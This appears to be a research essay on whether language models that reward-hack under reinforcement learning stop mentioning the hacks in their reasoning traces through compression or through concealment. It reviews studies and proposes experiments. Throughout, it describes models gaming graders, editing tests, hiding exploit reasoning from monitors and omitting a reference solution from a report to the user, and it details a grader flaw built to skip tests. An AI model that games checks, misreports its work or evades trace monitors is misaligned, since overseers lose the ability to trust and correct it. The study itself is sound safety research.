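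Anthropic did not see clear examples of similarly overt reasoning in the final model. It asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to review a draft of the assessment against internal discussions. The review recommended confirming that a claim about late training was based on checking the released version across the relevant kinds of tasks. It also noted that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable.

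To find awareness of graders that did not appear in the traces, the company sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the model's activations at 50 random tokens in each. A natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions, produced a description for each token. A Claude model then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader.

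In around 5% of episodes, this method found awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. A second classifier checked for exploitative awareness, meaning the model seemed to be adapting its behavior to game the grader. It found this in 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading.

Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. Fifty tokens are a small part of a long episode, so the 5% figure could be too low, and the classifiers may make mistakes. The figure shows that awareness could be present without appearing in the text. But because it is an average over all of reinforcement learning, it doesn't show whether the model once wrote about graders and later stopped.

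### Changes over the training of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic measured that kind of change for its next model. Its *System Card* (2026) covers two configurations of this model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have different safeguards. The measurements come from another version of the model, and Anthropic warns that the final model could differ significantly.

The researchers divided their coding environments into those with a high and a low risk that the model would exploit the grader. At successive checkpoints, they measured passive awareness (the belief that a grader exists) and exploitative awareness in the model's activations. They also used a monitor to check the traces from these checkpoints for signs of grader awareness, by searching for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task.

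All three rose during training in the high-risk environments. Passive awareness rose more than exploitative awareness, and the trace monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the activation method. Almost none of the awareness the researchers found in the activations appeared in the text.

That gap doesn't show that the model was hiding its reasoning. Much of the awareness was passive, and a model that expects a grader has no particular reason to mention it while fixing a bug. The trace monitor also relied on an indirect sign of awareness, so it may have missed some statements about graders.

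The direction of the changes is more informative. Stated and unstated awareness both rose, whereas one would expect stated awareness to fall if training had mainly moved reasoning about graders out of the text. The stated *share* could still have fallen if unstated awareness grew faster, just as the verbalization rate can fall while mentions per response rise. But a falling share would be evidence of compression only if the unstated awareness had replaced reasoning that earlier traces spelled out.

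Awareness of the grader somewhat influenced the model's behavior. When the researchers suppressed its representation in the activations, the model less often presented minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its good conduct or declared that it was following the user's instructions. The model's reward for behavior in these environments also fell. Suppression mostly affected style, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behavior. Awareness was much lower in transcripts from the company's internal use of the model.

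One training episode comes closer to a concealed hack. A coding agent was working in a repository whose history contained the finished reference solution, and the task did not forbid looking at it. The model acknowledged the solution in its trace and justified matching it as reasonable engineering, but did not mention it in its final report to the user. Where the model justified this choice, the autoencoder's output described reasoning that had to "appear as 'good engineering practice'" and not just as matching the grader.

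If that description is accurate, the model's stated justification was a deliberate cover. But Anthropic cautions that these tools can hallucinate, and that a description may reflect ideas the model associates with its situation but does not act on. The model did disclose the graded task and the reference solution in its trace, but it left out its motive, which is the hardest part to verify by other means.

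The company never directly rewarded or penalized the model for its probe readings. But it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, which puts weaker, indirect pressure on what the probes can detect.

### Motives for pleasing a grader

None of these measurements shows why a model would want to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. Their gap doesn't distinguish these motives, because in both cases the model's behavior follows its beliefs about the grader.

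A stated motive might not settle the question either. Suppose a model writes that giving the answer the grader expects would keep training from changing its values, rejects this idea, and gives that answer anyway. It may have acted on the idea despite rejecting it, or it may have chosen the answer simply because it would earn reward.

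## Which measurements could tell compression from concealment

To show that training compressed a hack into an automatic behavior, researchers would have to follow one hack from early traces where the model reasons through it to later traces where the model uses it without that reasoning. Nothing else in the training run could have pushed the model to leave the reasoning out. The table compares the six main cases on these points.

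| Case | Measure | Same hack at every checkpoint? | Reasoned out first? | Pressure on the trace | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Monitor's score on hints in test prompts | Training rewarded no hack | Does not apply | Format reward only | Rise, then level off |
| Baker and colleagues | Trace monitor's recall | Yes, mostly test editing | Yes without the penalty, unclear with it | None in one run, a penalty on stated intent in the other | Rise without the penalty, fall to near zero with it |
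| Beigi and colleagues | Answers about exploits, compared with traces | Three exploits, pooled | In one published example | None known | More explicit in the example |
| Golechha and colleagues, with UK AISI's follow-up | Traces that don't match the program | Three exploits, pooled | Apparently not, under the KL penalty | KL penalty in some runs | Common in Olmo without the penalty, scarcer with it |
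| *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* | Reward earned from cut traces | Yes, one planted flaw per run | Not shown | Weak KL penalty in math | Scarce for direct hints |
| OpenAI, on o3 | Responses that discuss graders or oversight | Successful hacks were very rare | Does not apply | Safety training after the main checkpoints | Rise, then mixed |

Baker and colleagues' run without a penalty is the only one to track a single hack that the agent reasoned out in a trace free of direct pressure. Mentions of the hack rose in that run. Mentions fell in their run with the penalty, but the penalty explains the fall. Where researchers pooled three exploits, the rate of mentions could change just because the agent shifted from one exploit to another.

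### Five tests and their predicted results

The two forms of concealment, an omission that training rewarded and an intention to avoid detection, predict different results. The table shows what to expect from a late checkpoint that hacks without mentioning it.

| Test | Compression | Training rewarded the omission | The model aims to avoid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the trace | Hack survives | Hack survives if the model no longer needs the steps | Hack survives unless the trace carries disguised steps |
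| Ask about the exploit | Model can explain it | Model can explain it | Model may explain it in other code but deny it in its own |
| Say whether anyone will read the trace | No change | No change, unless the penalty came with a cue | More mentions when the model believes nobody will read |
| Make the exploit need several new steps | Steps appear openly | Steps appear, perhaps without an admission | Fewer hacks, or disguised steps |
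| Lift the pressure on the trace | Silence stays, since no pressure caused it | Mentions may return | Silence stays while the model expects a reader |

These predictions are inferred from the definitions and are not published findings, except for part of the row on harder exploits. That part comes from UK AISI, which expects a trace to describe any hack that the model needs written reasoning to find, even under a KL penalty.

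If a hack survives when the trace is removed, as TRACE does in stages, the test can't identify why the trace doesn't mention it. If the hack fails, the innocent-looking text must have contributed something, so the hack is not a pure reflex. Repeating the test on the same hack at every checkpoint would also show when the model stopped needing its trace. But a penalty could have forced the model to manage without those reasoning steps, so the checkpoints still have to come from a run without a penalty.

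Direct questions are weaker evidence because a model can work out the exploit afresh from the code it is shown. Beigi and colleagues found a disclosure gap throughout training, with the model's answers scoring higher than its traces. This counts slightly against compression, which should produce a gap that starts small and widens as less of the reasoning appears in the trace. But their score combined three abilities, so it may not reflect changes in exploit reasoning alone.

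This test would be better if researchers asked the model about both its own code and identical code from someone else. Compression gives no reason for the answers to differ. But rationalization could make them differ, and it may be why the 7B Qwen model trained by Hu and colleagues excused in its own code what it condemned in general. Questions can also provoke the reasoning that researchers want to measure. One researcher behind *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* wrote that nearly any interaction with o3's late checkpoint set off long speculation about what the environment was really for. He thought this made honesty tests a poor guide to the model's motives.

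Telling the model whether anyone will read its trace is the best of the five measurements for detecting an intention to hide. If the model mentions a hack much more often when it believes the trace is private, compression can't easily explain the change. A lack of change is ambiguous. The model may not believe what it is told, as when the late o3 checkpoint dismissed a warning of human review as a bluff. It might also try to hide a hack and fail, since OpenAI's post on trace control reports that current reasoning models struggle to control their traces even when told that someone is monitoring them.

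Researchers could get around the disbelief by training copies of the model on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did to change models' beliefs about graders. One copy's documents would say that its developers read every trace, and another's that they delete traces unread. Researchers could train a third copy on documents saying that developers read only final answers, to test whether merely mentioning oversight changes the traces. They would need to check what each copy believes before comparing how often the traces mention reward hacking.

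Removing the pressure is informative mainly if mentions come back quickly. UK AISI's runs with the KL penalty only on the program come close to this test. But those were separate runs, so they show what happens when the pressure is never applied, not whether a model that has stopped mentioning its hacks starts again once the pressure is removed.

Using a reward switch, Beigi and colleagues compared how long hacking took to return with how long it had first taken to appear. Researchers could run a similar test partway through a run by removing a penalty, counting the steps until the model mentions the hack again, and comparing that count with the count for a model that had never mentioned it. Slow recovery would prove little, because once the penalty is gone, an open hack and a silent one earn the same reward and training does not favor mentioning the hack.

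### Exploits that need written steps

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task required them to reason in writing.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* reports a similar pattern for hacks learned in training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems whose prompts gave away the correct answer. Some prompts stated the answer directly, and others gave it as a calculation of one, two or three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for an answer of 12. With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. It took longer with each added step of calculation, but its reward ended close to 1 in every case.

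A 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch hacks that relied on harder hints, but it failed on the direct hint and on a grader that accepted any negative number, where the model had nothing to work out. The researchers conclude that a model has to write out a hint it must calculate, which gives the monitor text it can detect the hack from.

The monitor was tested on models that had finished training, so the result doesn't show whether the calculation would have faded with more training. A good detection rate also doesn't mean that the model admitted anything, because arithmetic unrelated to the problem may look suspicious by itself.

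METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) distinguishes between showing reasoning steps and admitting to the use of a clue. It tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B on math problems they couldn't solve unaided, using 131 clues to the answers, some trivial and some requiring real work. To measure how much a model needed its trace, METR made it answer immediately for each clue and estimated the probability it gave to the right answer. If that probability was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring written reasoning.

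Among 21,272 responses that used complex clues, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The traces were unreliable even for these clues under the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue. METR illustrates the difference with an invented trace that shows the clue's multiplication but falsely attributes it to a dream.

A harder exploit can therefore make a model write out its steps again without describing them honestly. Researchers who use difficulty to tell the explanations apart should count written steps and honest descriptions separately. A model that had only compressed an easy hack should write the new steps plainly, while one that aims to avoid detection has a reason to invent a false story like the dream. Still, a false story is only weak evidence of intent, because earlier training can also teach a model to make its work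 look legitimate.

METR's results don't depend on training that rewarded the clues, and the prompts pushed the models hard to use them. A monitor given the problem, trace and answer, but not the clue, caught 99% of clue use even when the clue needed no written reasoning. It cleared about 96% of the genuine solutions. A correct answer to a very hard problem probably looks odd without a derivation, but a program that exits before its tests run may not leave such an obvious gap in the trace.

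In 2026, Dhoot repeated the experiment by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models from six families. On simple hints, the rate at which models followed the hint without disclosing it exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points (GPT-OSS-120B and a Nemotron model) to 38 points (GPT-5.5). On complex hints, it exceeded the baseline by at most 5 points. Dhoot notes that models may ignore complex hints because they can't decode them or because they are less inclined to cheat when they have to reason about it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

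Dhoot then measured how much each model needed its trace to decode a hint:

decode-necessity = accuracy with reasoning − accuracy when forced to answer at once.

If a model decodes 98% of hints with a trace and 30% without one, its decode-necessity is 68 percentage points. Decode-necessity depended on both the model and the task. Without any written work, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could use hints that required multiplying large numbers, while Olmo 3 32B and GPT-OSS-120B could decode almost nothing.

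Even where decode-necessity was near zero, the models left the hint out of their traces in fewer than 30% of the responses that followed the hint. Being easy to use therefore isn't enough on its own to keep a hint out of the trace. Similarly, Baker and colleagues' unpenalized agent kept stating its plans to edit tests. But Dhoot studied finished models and didn't train them to follow the hints. Months of training that rewards one hack could have a different effect.

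In UK AISI's no-reasoning test, current models almost always found known exploits without writing out steps. The test included tasks from EvilGenie, ImpossibleBench and Apollo Research's scheming tests. UK AISI says a safety-trained model wouldn't usually use these exploits, so the test measures whether models can find them rather than whether they tend to use them.

This result helps explain silent hacking but makes compression harder to demonstrate. If a model can find an exploit without a reasoning trace before training begins, a later silent hack doesn't show that training removed any necessary steps. Running the same test at every checkpoint would be more useful, because a rise from near zero would show that the model had learned to find the exploit without a trace. Even then, UK AISI points out that a KL penalty might gradually remove the reasoning from a hack that the model first worked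 out in writing. The penalty would then make the traces look compressed.

Difficulty also affects only the reasoning that the exploit needs. OpenAI notes that models might not need to write out metagaming, even when traces are still useful for monitoring other behavior. A model may need to write three lines of arithmetic to exploit a flaw but still omit a one-step thought about who is monitoring it.

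### Openings that already discuss the exploit

A method from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, could directly measure the link between exploit reasoning and the hack. It starts the model's reasoning trace with the first words of a trace about an exploit, then lets the model continue. At each checkpoint, EleutherAI records the probability the model assigns to this opening and how often a hack follows.

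The purpose was to estimate hack rates before hacks become common enough to count. Suppose a model would write a certain opening once in 10,000 responses and hacks in 30% of its continuations. That opening then accounts for three hacks in every 100,000 responses. For many openings *y* drawn from another source, the estimate is the average of

(1 if a hack follows, otherwise 0) × *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*),

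where *p* is the opening's probability under the model being tested and *q* is its probability under the source. The ratio corrects for the fact that the source writes about exploits far more often than the model does.

The openings have to resemble what the tested model would write itself. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS-20B on exploit solutions without reasoning, then had the copy reason and used the beginnings of its traces as openings. At the first checkpoint, 100 words from the copy led to a hack 18.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tested model also assigned a much higher probability to the copy's text, with an average log-probability of −146, compared with −328 for Claude's.

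The estimates were still far too low early on. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a hack rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. By the last three checkpoints, the estimates were too high by a factor of 1.7 to 3.9. Their trend correctly predicted which types of exploit would become common, but EleutherAI cautions that the task was easy, since it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

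The early failure is relevant to compression. EleutherAI searched the traces of naturally occurring hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in the traces of three of the four hacks at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of 56 hacks at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of 192 hacks at checkpoint 44. The model at first reached hacks unintentionally, through ordinary reasoning, and its hacks began to look deliberate only later. Openings about exploits therefore did not match the way it usually came to hack at the early checkpoints.

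That order is the reverse of what compression would produce. It comes from supervised fine-tuning on example exploits, so reinforcement learning might not produce it. A word list can also miss deliberate hacks described in other terms. But the result shows why a count of early silent hacks can mislead, since some may be accidents.

To adapt the method to compression, researchers could take openings from an early checkpoint of the same run, at a time when the model still reasoned the hack out. They would insert these openings at every later checkpoint. For comparison, they would also insert openings of ordinary problem solving and make the model answer with no trace at all. An invented example shows the pattern that compression predicts:

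| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that open with exploit reasoning on their own | 70% | 5% |
| Hack rate after an exploit opening | 85% | 92% |
| Hack rate after an ordinary opening | 6% | 90% |
| Hack rate with no trace | 4% | 89% |

Exploit reasoning raises the hack rate by 79 percentage points over ordinary reasoning at the early checkpoint, but by only 2 points at the late one. By the late checkpoint, the model has also stopped writing exploit reasoning.

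A penalty on mentions could leave a model in the same final state as compression, so telling them apart depends on the order of events. Under compression, the difference in hack rates should shrink before exploit openings become rare, because the model drops the reasoning after it stops being useful. A penalty should make the openings rare as soon as it takes effect, even if they would still raise the hack rate. This prediction, like the table's pattern, is an inference that EleutherAI did not test.

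The method might also expose some intentional hiding. A model that wants to avoid detection could hack less after an opening that reveals the hack, whereas the opening should make no difference if the hack is a reflex. Researchers would need to word the openings in several ways, since a model may change its vocabulary, as o3 did with "watchers". They would also need to compare the probability of exploit openings with that of ordinary openings of the same length, because a general change in writing style could otherwise look like a loss of exploit reasoning.

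### An experiment on one exploit

A decisive experiment needs an exploit that a model must at first work out in writing but could learn to carry out without written reasoning. One possible design combines parts of existing studies. EleutherAI's test problems include graders that skip all tests when a program contains a certain phrase in a comment. The experiment could replace that phrase with a number that changes with each problem.

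Suppose the grader skips the tests if a comment contains the number you get by multiplying the problem number by 7, adding 3, and taking the remainder after division by 97. For problem 58, the steps give 406, 409 and 21. A debug log in the prompt reveals the rule. Anyone can verify the hack from the program alone. The intermediate numbers also make the reasoning easy to find in the trace without relying entirely on a model judge. A random guess would succeed about 1% of the time. Testing on problem numbers held back from training would show whether the model had learned the calculation or memorized a list of answers.

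The choice of model matters because some models rarely learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the 8B and 14B Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on other exploits, GPT-OSS-20B used new ones unprompted in about 25% of cases, compared with under 5% for Qwen 3 32B. But UK AISI's GPT-OSS models wrote two traces, which would complicate the count.

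The 32B Olmo 3 model looks more suitable. It described its hacks when UK AISI trained it without a KL penalty, and Dhoot found that it could decode almost no hints without reasoning. Golechha and colleagues found that both of their Olmo models learned to hack from documents about the exploits, without a prompt describing them, while both GPT-OSS models did not. Before starting, researchers would check that Olmo gets the number right with a reasoning trace and almost never without one.

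Training would begin with a reward for passing the flawed tests and no pressure on the trace. It would continue until hacking reached *SimHack*'s threshold of half of all responses and most hacked traces contained the calculation. If the calculation never became common, the experiment would stop there, since there would be nothing to compress. Otherwise, the researchers would copy the model and continue training the copies under different conditions:

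- the same outcome reward, with nothing else changed
- a penalty on long traces, whatever they contain
- a penalty on traces in which a monitor finds the exploit
- a KL penalty toward the original Olmo model
- a KL penalty toward the copied checkpoint, which already describes the hack
- a sound grader, under which the hack earns nothing

The copy with the sound grader would show how much the traces change through further training alone. Comparing the two KL conditions would test whether the penalty removes mentions only when the reference model seldom writes them. Every condition needs several random seeds, because the onset of hacking varied between repeated runs in *SimHack*. With 400 hacks per checkpoint, the 95% margin of error on a verbalization rate near 50% would be about 5 percentage points. Hacks would become too rare under the sound grader to measure the rate with that precision.

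At each checkpoint, the researchers would count traces with the calculation and traces that admit the exploit. They would also measure the hack rate with no trace and after the inserted openings. At the end, they would change the multiplier from 7 to 11, tell the model whether anyone would read its trace, and lift the penalties. The explanations predict different combinations of results:

| Measurement | Compression | Training rewarded the omission | The model aims to avoid detection |
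|---|---|---|---|
| Where mentions fall | Under the outcome reward alone or the length penalty | Under the monitor penalty or the KL penalty toward the original model | Mainly under the monitor penalty |
| Correct numbers without a trace | Become common before mentions fall | May become common only after the pressure begins | May stay rare, with the steps disguised in the trace |
| New multiplier | Calculation returns openly | Calculation returns, with or without an admission | Calculation returns in disguise, or hacking falls |
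| Model believes the trace is private | No change | No change | Mentions return |

The clearest evidence for compression would be a fall in mentions of the hack under the outcome reward alone, after the model had learned to produce correct numbers without a reasoning trace. A fall only under the length penalty would show that the model can perform the hack without writing out the reasoning, but needs an incentive to stop writing it. If the calculation stayed in the trace long after the model stopped needing it, the reasoning would be a leftover, as *Vestigial reasoning in RL* predicts.

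Removing the trace would be much more informative here than with an early exit, because the model can't produce the right number without doing the calculation somewhere. If silent hacks disappeared when researchers removed the trace, the steps must have been hidden in text that looked harmless. Rewording the trace while keeping its apparent meaning would help locate them. If the hacks survived, the model must have learned to calculate the number internally or recall it, and the held-back problem numbers would help distinguish calculation from recall.

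Some combinations of results would remain ambiguous. A monitor penalty could first teach the model to leave the calculation out of its trace, and that omission could then force it to learn to hack by reflex. Concealment would explain the hack earlier in training, and compression would explain it later. A model that never believed its trace was private would also look the same as one with nothing to hide, regardless of what happened to the calculation.
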